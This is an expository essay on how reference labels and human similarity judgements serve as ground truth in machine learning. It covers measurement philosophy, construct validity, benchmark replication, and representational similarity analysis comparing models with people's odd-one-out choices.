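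Philosophers disagree about what such agreement establishes. Chang argues that science cannot attain truth as correspondence to reality, and that progress means improvement by science's own standards. Isaac replies that methods with different assumptions could hardly converge on one precise number unless something in the world determined it. Because all the methods assumed that matter consists of particles, he takes their agreement to support the value of the constant and not the existence of particles.

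Isaac's limit also applies to labels, since agreement between methods supports only what they did not all assume. If two groups of crowd workers follow the same instructions and agree, that can show that the instructions are clear, but not that they are right. A radiologist's reading, a biopsy and the patient's health five years later are much better to compare, because they can be wrong for different reasons.

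His argument doesn't carry over completely, because he defines measurement as placing things in a space with distances, which excludes sorting them into categories such as "fresh" and "not fresh". One reason to treat the two differently is that two methods rarely agree to three digits by luck, whereas two people tossing coins would agree on a yes-or-no question half the time. Agreement on a thousand such questions can still rule out luck, but the methods may agree because they draw the boundary in the same way.

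### Does this work for people's judgements?

Uher (2025), in *Statistics is not measurement*, argues that psychology lacks what made this work in physics. A thermometer responds to heat in a lawful way, and scientists can trace how a temperature becomes a number. A questionnaire relies instead on a person to interpret its words, decide what they refer to and choose a box to tick, and researchers seldom ask how people do this.

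Her evidence includes a study of one item from a popular personality questionnaire, "tends to find fault with others". When 112 people described how a high scorer would behave, some described a condescending person, others a picky one, a person with low self-esteem, or an honest and upright perfectionist. On average, each person considered only about two meanings, so people who gave the same answer could be making quite different judgements.

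She also doubts that agreement between items means much. Programs that compared only the wording of questionnaire items could account for 60–86% of the variance that researchers commonly find in people's answers. If people rated high on "is often rude" are also rated high on "is often impolite", this may show that the two phrases mean nearly the same thing, and little about how anyone behaves. In the equations above, this effect of language would be part of the shared error s.

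Uher concludes that psychological ratings can be predictive without measuring what they describe. This criticism seems to apply to many reference labels too, since an annotator who marks a comment "toxic" also has to interpret that word.

One reply is that her own evidence shows mutual correction in psychology. In studies she cites, researchers counted how often individuals performed different acts of aggression and also had observers rate the same individuals. The ratings of different acts correlated strongly, but the counts correlated only weakly to moderately. The researchers found a fault in the ratings by comparing them with the counts, which did not depend on the meaning of the rating items, much as Regnault found a fault in mercury thermometers.

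Isaac describes a more successful case. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz had people match colours and used their choices to work out how sensitive the eye's receptors are to different kinds of light. In the twentieth century, physiologists recorded nerve signals from retinal tissue, including that of cows, and got very similar results. So human judgements can show the kind of convergence that Uher finds missing. But the physiologists could record signals from the retina, and there is no known corresponding organ for toxicity.

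The principle of single value may not apply when five readers see different emotions in a comment. Five thermometers in a room are measuring one temperature, but the readers may not be judging something that has a single correct value. A team can partly restore the principle by making the target more specific, for example the share of a forum's regular users who find a comment offensive. That share has one value at a given time. If it is 60%, two random samples of 100 users will typically differ by around 7 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points would suggest a problem with the sampling or the questions. This is Regnault's test applied to opinions, and like his, it would miss an error common to both measurements, such as a question that misled both samples in the same way.

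### What a score allows people to conclude

Psychologists have long had to validate tests without a better reference. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed an approach for qualities that no single criterion adequately defines. Researchers state how the quality should relate to other things, then check whether the test scores show those relations. A test of anxiety should give higher scores just before an exam, agree with other measures of anxiety, and have little to do with vocabulary. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations a nomological network. Construct validity concerns whether a test captures the intended quality.

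If an expected relation fails to appear, the test may be bad or the theory may be wrong. Regnault reduced this ambiguity by assuming almost nothing about heat, but a psychologist can't validate a test of anxiety without assuming something about anxiety. Uher's worry about wording also applies, because the relations in a network of questionnaire items may come mainly from the meanings of the words.

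Freiesleben and Zezulka apply construct validity to machine learning benchmarks. They write the general form of an inference from scores as:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for extra assumptions, and I for the conclusion. The symbol ∧ means "and". On this view, a test isn't valid or invalid in itself, because the same scores may support one conclusion and not another. A rival view in psychology makes validity a property of the test, for example that the quality causes the scores. The more a conclusion claims, the more assumptions it usually needs:

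| Conclusion from a high score | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| The model would score about as well on new items from the same source | The test items are independent of the model, come from one population and are numerous enough |
| It would do well on other tests of the same task | Performance holds up across datasets and scoring rules |
| It is good at the task itself | The items, labels and scoring rule represent the task |
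| It is useful for a particular decision | The scoring rule reflects the costs of mistakes, and the test resembles the real setting |

The first conclusion can be true even if many labels are wrong, because it is only about agreement with more labels from the same process. A team has to defend the third conclusion if it wants to say that a model recognises dogs, not just that it matches ImageNet's dog labels.

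A scoring rule that checks only for the reference label can reject sensible guesses. The ImageNet contest counted a model as correct if the reference label was among its five guesses. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would count as correct. The guesses "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" would count as wrong, though they could all be sensible for a picture of a dog on a street.

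Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing its assumptions, collecting evidence for and against each, and narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. This makes clear which assumptions a critic would have to attack, but it doesn't end the regress, because the evidence has assumptions of its own.

### Building a second reference

Another way to check a reference is to rebuild it with some of the choices changed. In the best-known attempt, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that well-known models of the time, such as AlexNet and ResNet, did about 11–14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same.

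Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to small differences in how the two teams had collected the images. Another possible explanation was overuse of the old test set. Researchers had spent years keeping whatever scored well on it, so models could have become suited to those particular images. But newer models would then be expected to have lost the most accuracy, and they lost less than older ones. Högberg and colleagues cite the result as evidence that a change in sampling alone can greatly affect accuracy.

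Later work with other image collections found the same pattern of large drops and stable rankings. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which model is better, but not about how often a model is wrong in general. They describe the ranking as almost perfectly preserved when 16 models moved to other classification tasks, but the correlation they report in a footnote seems weaker than that, at 0.55, rising to 0.86 for large datasets.

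A second reference can show that a result depends on particular choices, but not which reference is right. It will also repeat any fault in the choices that both references share. Copying ImageNet's procedure, for example, meant also giving each picture only one label.

### Waiting for the outcome

Later events can sometimes show which of two references was better, without anyone relabeling the data. Suppose two panels of radiologists label 1,000 scans for cancer and disagree on 100 of them. Five years later, 30 of those 100 patients have cancer. Panel A had flagged 24 of the 30, along with 20 of the 70 who stayed healthy. Panel A was therefore correct on 74 of the disputed scans and panel B on the other 26.

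The outcome is an imperfect check on a label. A tumour that began after the scan can make a panel look wrong even though it correctly called the scan clear, and treatment can prevent the outcome that a correct label would predict. Good prediction also doesn't show that a label records the intended target, as with the medical bills used as a measure of illness.

Even records of the weather depend partly on models. WeatherBench, a benchmark for forecasts, compares them with a dataset called ERA5, which combines measurements from around the world with forecasts from a physical model, HRES, to fill gaps and correct errors. HRES is also one of the forecasting systems that researchers compare with newer ones. If this overlap favours anyone, it should favour HRES, so it makes GraphCast's better scores on several measures more convincing. (Models trained on earlier years of ERA5 may also have learned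 some of its quirks, which would push the other way.)

Poor predictions are harder to interpret. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used survey data from about 4,200 American families to predict how 15-year-olds and their households were doing. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Life may be hard to predict, but researchers who interviewed 40 of the families also found recording errors and missing information. One girl did better at school than predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not asked about.

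### Planting known answers

A team can also create items whose answers it knows and check whether its labelling procedure produces those answers. Researchers test evaluation methods in the same way and call this model recovery. According to Högberg and colleagues, people sometimes describe synthetic data as the "perfect" or "known" truth, because whoever makes the data controls the answers.

Suppose a team adds 100 artificial nodules to lung scans, and its radiologists find 90 of them along with 300 real ones. If real nodules are as easy to see as artificial ones, there are about 333 real nodules, and the labels miss 33. If the radiologists find only 60% of real nodules, there are 500, and the labels miss 200. The team can't determine from the artificial nodules which estimate is right. It would learn more if the radiologists found few of the artificial nodules, because a procedure that misses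 obvious artificial nodules probably misses subtler real ones too.

### Testing a labeller without reference labels

*Labelling Data with Unknown References* (de Wynter, 2025) proposes the No-Data Algorithm, which decides whether to trust a labeller, such as an LLM judge, without labelled examples. The algorithm uses ideas from zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that it knows a secret without revealing the secret.

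The method assumes that a label follows from a list of yes-or-no criteria, the rubric, and a rule for combining them. For example, a comment might count as toxic if it meets at least two of three criteria: it contains an insult, a threat or a slur. The test of each item goes like this:

1. The labeller receives a comment, say one with an insult and a threat but no slur. It must produce or select a similar comment and give a label. It can't change either afterwards.
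2. A verifier picks one of two challenges at random. One checks whether parts of the new comment meet the same criteria as parts of the original. The other checks whether the two comments as wholes get the same answers on the rubric.
3. If the labeller passes, the test repeats for a fixed number of rounds. If it fails, the algorithm records a failure and, with a chosen probability, replaces the label with the opposite one.

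By de Wynter's calculation, a labeller that is bluffing survives each round with probability 1/4, so it survives three with probability 1/64, or about 1.6%. (A labeller that could always fake one of the two challenges would survive half the rounds, so the calculation presumably also assumes that faking often fails.)

One experiment used strings of zeros and ones as the items. A decision tree, which is a simple model, passed the challenges on 100% of items of the kind it had learned to label and on 5% of items of an unfamiliar kind. The language model o3-mini passed on 81% and 28%, respectively. The pass rate was therefore a good sign of which task each labeller knew.

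The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. As written, neither challenge uses the label. A labeller could produce a suitable second comment, with an insult and a threat, then call it "not toxic" and still pass. De Wynter's accuracy formula excludes this by assuming that the labeller bluffs on exactly those items that it mislabels. Under that assumption, with two equally common labels, a labeller that is right 80% of the time could reach about 88% after three rounds per item if the algorithm flips 40% of the failed labels:

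1 − 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.4/64) ≈ 0.88

A labeller might know the criteria but not how to combine them. De Wynter tested labellers that only pretended to know the rule for combining criteria, and their pass rates fell on the familiar items, which is some evidence that the method can detect such labellers.

The verifier also has to apply the criteria correctly. A short program can do this for strings of zeros and ones, but a person or another model has to decide what counts as an insult in real comments. Someone would have to check those decisions too.

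De Wynter acknowledges that when the true criteria are unknown, the guarantee covers only those the user has chosen. If a rubric counts every crater without an earlier image as "not fresh", a labeller that follows it can pass every challenge on the three-year-old crater and still be wrong about whether it is fresh.

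## How are a model's representations compared with human ones?

Researchers usually compare a model's representations with human ones indirectly. They present the same items to a model and a group of people, estimate how similar each pair of items is to the model and to the people, and calculate how well the two sets of similarities match. They can compute the model's similarities directly from its internal numbers, but they have to infer the human ones from people's judgements or brain recordings. The human data serve as the ground truth, and they vary with the items, the question, the context and the people.

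### What there is to compare

A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses internally to encode an input. When a vision model processes a photograph of a dog, each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, which anyone with access to the model can record.

Nobody can copy such a list out of a person. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) trace this difficulty to John Locke, who considered whether anyone could find out if two people experience the same colour differently. They explain that cognitive scientists typically treat people as black boxes and infer their representations from behaviour. They use "representational alignment" to mean the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree.

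Brain recordings are more direct, but they don't provide a matching list either. An fMRI scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. No particular voxel corresponds to the fifth number in a model's vector.

One solution is to compare relations between items instead of the items themselves. Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed this in 1970 under the name "second-order isomorphism". For example, we can check whether a model and a person both treat a dog as more like a horse than like a canoe, even if we have no way to tell whether their representations of a dog resemble each other.

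### Comparing two tables

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, turns this idea into a calculation. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues set it out in 2008, and it has become the standard method. It has three steps:

1. Make a table for the model with the similarity of every pair of items.
2. Make the same table for people.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two tables, counting each pair once.

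Suppose a model encodes four photographs with two numbers each: a dog as (2, 0), a horse as (2, 1), a horse-drawn carriage as (1, 2) and a canoe as (0, 2). A common measure of similarity is the inner product, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. For the dog and the horse, it is 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4. People rate the similarity of each pair of photographs from 0 to 10.

| Pair | Model's similarity | People's average rating |
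|---|---|---|
| Dog and horse | 4 | 8 |
| Dog and carriage | 2 | 2 |
| Dog and canoe | 0 | 1 |
| Horse and carriage | 4 | 5 |
| Horse and canoe | 2 | 2 |
| Carriage and canoe | 4 | 6 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.89, where 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 means they have no linear relation. The main mismatch is that the horse is equally similar to the dog and the carriage in the model, while people find it much more similar to the dog.

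The method works regardless of how many numbers a model uses or what order they are in. Swapping the model's two numbers for every photograph, so that the dog became (0, 2), would leave every inner product the same. A second model with a thousand numbers per photograph, or a brain scan, would also produce six similarities.

Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, made such tables from EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp. They trained a program to tell from the recordings which of two objects a person was looking at. They used its accuracy as a measure of how dissimilar the brain's responses to the two objects were, with higher accuracy meaning greater dissimilarity. They repeated this at each moment after a picture appeared, which gave them a series of tables for each person.

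A researcher still has to make several choices before calculating anything, including which model layer, brain regions and similarity measure to use. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, point out that classical RSA also assumes every voxel contributes equally.

Some researchers study language models' representations without using the models' internal numbers. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 models questions of the form "which item is most similar to X: Y or Z?" about 128 everyday objects. They collected 35,000 answers from each model and calculated a set of vectors that fitted them. They chose this method partly because nobody has a general way to find the part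 of a language model that holds this kind of knowledge, and partly for fairness, since people are also tested through their answers rather than by examining their brains. The approach makes it easier to compare different models, but its "representations" summarise a model's answers and may not resemble the numbers inside it.

### The odd one out

Ratings are an awkward basis for the human table because people use scales differently, and one person's 8 may be another's 5. The odd-one-out task avoids this problem by asking people which of three pictures is least like the other two. Their choice implies that the remaining two are the most similar pair.

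The largest collection of such choices is part of THINGS, a database of objects and photographs that Hebart and others built for vision research. Hebart and colleagues report that 12,340 people made about 4.7 million choices about pictures of 1,854 objects. Those objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so people judged fewer than one in 200 of them.

Hebart and colleagues therefore had to estimate most of the table. They fitted a list of 66 numbers to each object, so that objects people tended to leave together got similar lists. They could interpret many of the numbers, such as those for how colourful an object is or how closely it relates to animals. The lists predicted about 64% of the choices left out of the fitting. Anyone who uses these lists as the human side of RSA is comparing a model with another model that was fitted to people's choices.

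A researcher can also skip the human table and test how well a model predicts the choices themselves. This requires a formula for turning similarities into choices. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, use the following one for pictures a, b and c:

P(c is the odd one out) = exp(S_ab/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

S_ab is the model's similarity for a and b, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The similarity of a and b is in the numerator because c is the odd one out when a and b belong together. T, the temperature, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the choice.

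Suppose the similarities are 2 for ab, 1 for ac and 0 for bc, and the temperature is 1:

| Odd one out | Remaining pair | Similarity | exp(similarity) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | a and b | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| b | a and c | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| a | b and c | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Each probability is the number in the fourth column divided by the column's total, 11.11. The probability of c rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at a temperature of 2. Temperature never changes the order of the three probabilities, so it doesn't affect accuracy if researchers count only whether the model's most probable choice matches the person's.

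### How high could a model score?

A model that guesses at random matches 33.3% of people's choices. Because people disagree about many triplets, no model that gives one answer per triplet can match 100%. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much people differ.

Most triplets in THINGS have only one person's answer, so the estimate comes from a separate set of 1,000 triplets, each judged by about 30 people. Avitan and Golan remove one person's answer to a triplet and check whether it matches the most common answer among the others. They repeat this for every person and every triplet, and the answers match 67.8% of the time on average.

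For example, if 20 people choose the canoe and 10 choose the dog, the canoe is the most common answer no matter whose answer is removed. It matches 20 of the 30 removed answers, so this triplet contributes 66.7%.

The estimate is probably a little low. If 10 people choose each of three pictures, removing one person's answer leaves 9 votes for that picture and 10 for each of the others, so the prediction is always wrong and the triplet contributes 0%. A model that always gave the same answer would be right a third of the time. Few triplets split so evenly, but a model could still score slightly above 67.8% without exceeding the true maximum.

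The word "ceiling" also implies that all differences between people are noise. A ceiling of about 67% could arise because two thirds of people always choose the canoe and one third always choose the dog, or because each person chooses the canoe two thirds of the time, more or less at random. In the first case, a model that knew who was answering could be right every time, and the apparent noise is human label variation.

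Hebart and colleagues have evidence that much of the disagreement is of the first kind. They gave some participants the same triplet twice and estimated a ceiling of 86.3% within a person, compared with 67.7–68.9% between people. They acknowledge that the within-person figure is probably too high, because the triplet was repeated after only 16 to 20 others and people may have remembered their answer. But memory alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 17 points.

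So a model that reaches 67.8% predicts one person's answer about as well as the most common answer among everyone else does. This may be what a researcher wants from a model of people in general, but the model may not have captured everything systematic in people's judgements, and it may not match any particular person.

### Which objects?

The choice of objects can make a crude model look good. Suppose a model only distinguishes animals from vehicles, giving two objects of the same kind a similarity of 1 and any other pair 0. For the four photographs above, its correlation with people's ratings is 0.84, nearly as high as the first model's 0.89. If the photographs had shown four breeds of dog, it would have given every pair the same similarity and missed any differences in people's ratings.

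The THINGS objects are much more varied than that. Hebart and colleagues contrast them with ImageNet, which has many dogs but no category for people. They chose the objects to represent nouns in American English, though, and acknowledge that this may bias the results. Every object can also be named and photographed, so the collection can't be used to study how people represent abstract concepts such as justice.

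A random triplet from such a broad collection often contains three unrelated things, so it gives little information about finer distinctions. This was one reason Hebart and colleagues expanded their dataset from 1.46 million choices to 4.7 million. Accuracy on new triplets hardly changed, but predictions of similarity within categories such as animals improved on seven of eight other datasets.

### Which question?

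In the THINGS task, each person decides what "odd" means. Kim and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving different groups different instructions. They recruited 695 students at the University of Sydney and used 190 of the THINGS objects. Some students picked the two objects that looked most alike, others picked the two most similar in concept, for example in what people use them for, and others picked the two they would most likely find together.

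One training example was a parrot, a chick and a tractor. The parrot and the chick are both birds, so the tractor is the odd one out if they are grouped by concept. If they are grouped by setting, the parrot is the odd one out, because the chick and the tractor could both be on a farm. A model whose similarities never change can't match both answers.

The three instructions produced different tables. Students who saw the objects' names gave similar results to students who saw pictures and had the same instruction. This mildly supports Studdiford and colleagues' decision to compare language models' answers about words with people's answers about photographs.

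The EEG recordings matched different tables at different times, so they didn't single out one as the true one. The table for appearance began to match brain activity about 108 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and the table for concepts began to match at 160 to 184 milliseconds, depending on the dataset. These figures leave out whatever the other two tables could explain. The table for settings added little, possibly because people were only watching pictures and had no reason to think about where the objects belong. A researcher who wants a single human representation from brain recordings therefore has to choose a moment, just as a researcher using judgements has to choose which question to ask.

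### In what context?

Similarity also depends on what else is in view. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) recall that in 1977 Amos Tversky rejected the idea of similarity as distance in a fixed space. He had evidence that people's judgements depend on context and can be asymmetric, so people may find A more like B than B is like A. A table with one number per pair can't record that. In 1986 Robert Nosofsky showed that distances can still predict judgements very well if the weight of each dimension varies with context.

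The invented vectors show how such weights work. For the dog (2, 0), the carriage (1, 2) and the canoe (0, 2), the most similar pair is the carriage and the canoe, with a similarity of 4, so the dog is the odd one out. Now suppose a picture of a deer makes people attend to animals, so that only the first number counts. The similarity of the carriage and the canoe falls to 0. The dog and the canoe stay at 0, and the dog and the carriage, which has a horse in front of it, stay at 2. The dog and the carriage are now the most similar pair, so the canoe is the odd one out.

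Born and colleagues report a real case like this, using data from an earlier experiment in which people saw one picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. The researchers turned these choices into odd-one-out trials with the central picture as context. When the central picture was a deer, the human choices implied that the odd one out among a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart was the canoe, but a model that ignored the deer picked the dog.

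They then trained models to adjust their similarities to the context. One model, a version of the vision model DINOv2 already adapted to human judgements, was 57.7% accurate at first, 59.8% after a general adjustment to the task, and 68.7% when the adjustment could also depend on the central picture. Across six models, taking account of context raised accuracy by about 7 to 10 percentage points over the general adjustment.

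This probably overstates how much context matters in an ordinary odd-one-out task. Nobody in the experiment chose an odd one out; the researchers took the two pictures a person had chosen, added one the person had passed over, and labelled that one as odd. The correct answer was therefore the picture the person had found less like the central one, so a model that couldn't see the central picture lacked the main clue. Born and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that the person never said the two chosen pictures were like each other.

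### Which people?

The THINGS participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that ImageNet's makers also used. Those who gave their age were about 37 on average, according to *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*. The participants are more varied than a class of psychology students, but they aren't representative of humanity. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a long line of research on whether people from different cultures, or children and adults, represent the world differently. Using one shared table means assuming that such differences are small enough to ignore.

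The brain recordings come from far fewer people. THINGS has fMRI data from three people and recordings of the brain's magnetic signals from four, each of whom attended 12 sessions. Hebart and colleagues defend this as a standard design in vision science that treats each person as a replication of the whole experiment. Their main results did recur from person to person, which is good evidence for features of vision that nearly everyone shares, but three people can't show how much a population varies.

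### Agreeing on ratings but not on structure

A model's average rating across a set of items can match people's even if the model groups the items differently. Suppose people rate three sentences 9, 9 and 3 for sarcasm, and a model rates them 9, 3 and 9. Both averages are 7, but people rate the first two sentences alike, while the model rates the first and third alike. If you tabulate the absolute difference between each pair of ratings, once for people and once for the model, the correlation between the two tables is −0.5.

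Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of gap in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*. People and language models rated 240 sentences, some of which contained idioms, jokes, sarcasm or Gen Z slang such as "This food is gas". For each sentence, they answered 40 questions, such as whether it was sarcastic or sentimental, on a scale from 1 to 10. The human ratings came from 211 undergraduates with an average age of about 19, who are well suited to judging Gen Z slang but might not represent older readers.

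The team first compared average ratings for each type of sentence. Then it used RSA, treating a sentence's 40 ratings as its vector and comparing the distances between sentences. These were the overall correlations with people when the models received the more detailed of two prompts:

| Model | Average ratings | Distances between sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.65 |
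| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.30 | 0.19 |

All four models matched people's ratings better than people's distances. With the simpler prompt, three did so again, but Llama matched distances (0.49) better than ratings (0.31). Larger versions of Gemma were not consistently closer to people than smaller ones on either measure.

Bollepally and colleagues suggest that similar outputs may come from different underlying representations. Their data can't show this, because both columns come from the models' outputs rather than their internal numbers, which the team never examined. Averaging may also explain part of the gap, because an average over many sentences smooths out a model's odd answers, while the distances between single sentences include all of them.

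To measure how consistent people were with each other, the team split the participants into two random groups. It reported a correlation between the groups' distances of 0.95–1.00 in one study but 0.75–0.85 in the other. GPT-4's correlations for non-scrambled sentences in the second study ranged from 0.60 to 0.85 across sentence types. These were close to the lower human baseline for some types but well below the higher one for all of them.

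### When people barely agree

The Human-Aligned Similarity Benchmark (HASB) compares models with people who often disagree with one another. In Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, 115 volunteers recruited through social media each made 25 judgements, for a total of 2,875. Each judgement was a choice between two pairs of items, such as two words and two pictures, according to which pair was more similar. The researchers then checked which pair 12 embedding models rated as more similar. (An embedding model turns words or images into vectors, often for use in search engines.)

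Seven text-only models agreed with people on 57–69% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Five multimodal models, which handle both text and images, agreed on 52–57%. These ranges aren't directly comparable because the text-only models were tested only on comparisons between pairs of words. The multimodal models did even worse on those comparisons, and some scored below 50%. The text-only models therefore seem better with words, although the exact scores are uncertain because there were only 100 such comparisons.

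The multimodal models also scored only 52–56% when the pairs mixed words and images. Li and colleagues suggest that training a model on both may make it less precise. The human answers are a problem too, because the 672 mixed comparisons received only 917 judgements, so most had a single person's answer. The word comparisons had about nine answers each.

One person's answer is a poor reference when people agree as little as they did here. On the 161 comparisons with exactly two answers, the two people agreed 52.8% of the time (a kappa of only 0.056). If a share p of people prefers one pair, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.528 when p is about 0.62. A model that always picked the more popular choice would match a single person's answer at most about 62% of the time on such comparisons. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it makes the models' 52–56%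 look less like a failure.

The low agreement is probably due in large part to how the team made the pairs. It shuffled a list of words and paired them at random, so people often had to decide which of two pairs of unrelated words was more similar. Li and colleagues interpret the disagreement as real differences in how people see similarity. It could equally be guessing, and there is no way to tell from the data because nobody judged the same comparison twice. THINGS has repeated trials for that purpose, and the team plans to give everyone a shared set of comparisons in its next version.

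## Does a high alignment score show that a model represents things as people do?

A high alignment score shows that the similarities a model computes between the test items, sometimes after adjustment, predict people's judgements of those items. It is weaker evidence that the model represents those items as people do, because different representations can lead to the same judgements. The score also can't show whether the model developed human-like representations on its own, since most models learn from text or labels that people wrote.

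### The argument from scores to representations

Researchers who find high scores usually reason in three steps:

1. People's judgements of similarity reveal how they represent things.
2. A model's representations predict those judgements.
3. So the model represents things in much the same way as people do.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two models the odd-one-out task, using the 4.7 million triplets that people had judged for THINGS. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision received photographs. Newer models have since replaced both. From each model's choices, the researchers estimated 66 numbers, or dimensions, for every object, as others had already done for people.

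Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, such as those for animals, food and electronics. Thirty-one of ChatGPT's dimensions and forty-two of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with at least one human dimension. That threshold is fairly low, because at a correlation of 0.4 one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. The models lacked the human dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things, but had separate dimensions for vegetables and headwear. In some triplets, people's choices seemed to depend on colour and ChatGPT's on something more abstract, such as whether an object protects people.

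Du and colleagues report that Gemini's 66 dimensions predicted Gemini's own individual choices at 85.9% of the noise ceiling. This figure measures how well the dimensions summarise Gemini's behaviour, so a program could score well without resembling people at all. For example, a program that grouped objects by the first letter of their names could score very well, because a short list of numbers could summarise its choices.

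### Do judgements reveal representations?

Nobody can check the first step directly in people, but researchers can check it in models whose internal numbers are public. Du and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1, which handles only text, and Qwen2-VL, which also handles images. They calculated the similarities of 48 objects from each model's answers and again from its internal vectors, then compared both with people's similarities:

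| Correlation between | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers and its vectors | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| The model's answers and people's | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| The model's vectors and people's answers | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Qwen's answers were much closer to people's answers than to its own vectors. Anyone who inferred its vectors from its answers alone would have been badly misled, and people's answers might be an equally poor guide to how they represent things mentally.

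A defender of the first step can reply that something inside Qwen must have produced its answers. The researchers compared one set of vectors using one measure of similarity, and the model may use other layers or give some numbers in the vectors more weight when it answers. Judgements would then reveal the representation a system uses to judge similarity, even if they don't reveal how it stores information in general.

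This reply seems right, but it narrows the conclusion. A high score would support the claim that a model and people use similar information when they judge similarity, but it wouldn't show that they do so when they name objects or decide which ones belong in the same room. People's own answers differed depending on whether Kim and colleagues asked about appearance, concepts or settings.

### Adjusting a model before scoring it

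The second step often fails unless researchers first adjust the model. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tested SigLIP, a vision model trained to match images with text. Its unadjusted vectors predicted 44.2% of people's choices in THINGS, where guessing gives 33.3%. After adjustment, they predicted 61.7%, not far below the noise ceiling of about 67%.

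The usual adjustment is linear probing, which fits a linear transformation of a model's representations to human data. Avitan and Golan write the new table of similarities as:

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ

X has a row for each picture and a column for each of the model's p numbers. W is a p × p table of weights, so each number in XW is a weighted sum of a picture's original numbers. Multiplying XW by its transpose, (XW)ᵀ, gives the inner product for every pair of pictures. A computer finds the weights that make people's recorded choices most probable, with a penalty for large changes to the original similarities. Since SigLIP uses 1,152 numbers per picture, a full table has 1,152², or about 1.3 million, adjustable weights.

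An invented example shows what the weights can do. Two models each encode a picture with one number for how much it looks like an animal and one for how red it is:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red fish | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Grey fish | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Red car | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Similarity of the two fish | 9 | 1 |
| Similarity of the red fish and the red car | 1 | 9 |
| Similarity of the grey fish and the red car | 0 | 0 |
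| Odd one out | Red car | Grey fish |

If people choose the car, model A is right and model B is wrong. But linear probing can multiply the first number in each of model B's vectors by 3 and divide the second by 3, which turns them into model A's vectors. The two models would then get the same score on any set of triplets, although one originally gave most weight to animals and the other to colour.

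A high score after linear probing therefore shows that a model contains the information that people use, in a form that weighted sums can extract. It doesn't show that this information has the same importance in the model's original representation as it does in people's.

Some adjustment is reasonable. Avitan and Golan point out that even a model that processes images much as people do is unlikely to match people exactly without fitting. People also differ, and the weight each person gives to colour may change with the context. Testing the adjusted model on held-out pictures checks whether the weights work for new pictures, but model B would pass that test too.

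### Can the best score identify the right model?

Researchers often compare many models and treat the one with the highest score as the best account of how people represent things. Avitan and Golan tested this practice with model recovery, in which they simulated data from a known model and checked whether the evaluation picked that model out. They used 20 vision models with varied designs and training:

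1. They fitted each model to 4.5 million human choices from THINGS by linear probing, and set its temperature so that its simulated answers would vary as much as people's.
2. They chose one model as the source and drew a synthetic answer from it for each triplet, as if a person had responded.
3. They refitted all 20 models, including the source in its original form, to these synthetic answers. None of them kept the weights from step 1.
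4. They checked which model best predicted the source's answers for pictures left out of the fitting.

They ran this 30 times with each of the 20 models as the source, which made 600 simulations for each of 18 dataset sizes. A perfect method would always rank the source first, while a useless one would do so 5% of the time.

| Triplets used for fitting | How often the true source came first |
|---|---|
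| Thousands | Under 20% |
| About 100,000 | Under 50% |
| 4.2 million | Under 80% |

Avitan and Golan describe 100,000 trials as typical of small-scale experiments, so the middle row is probably the most relevant to ordinary research. The bottom row has nearly as many trials as THINGS, and recovery had levelled off by that size, so collecting more data of the same kind would probably not help much.

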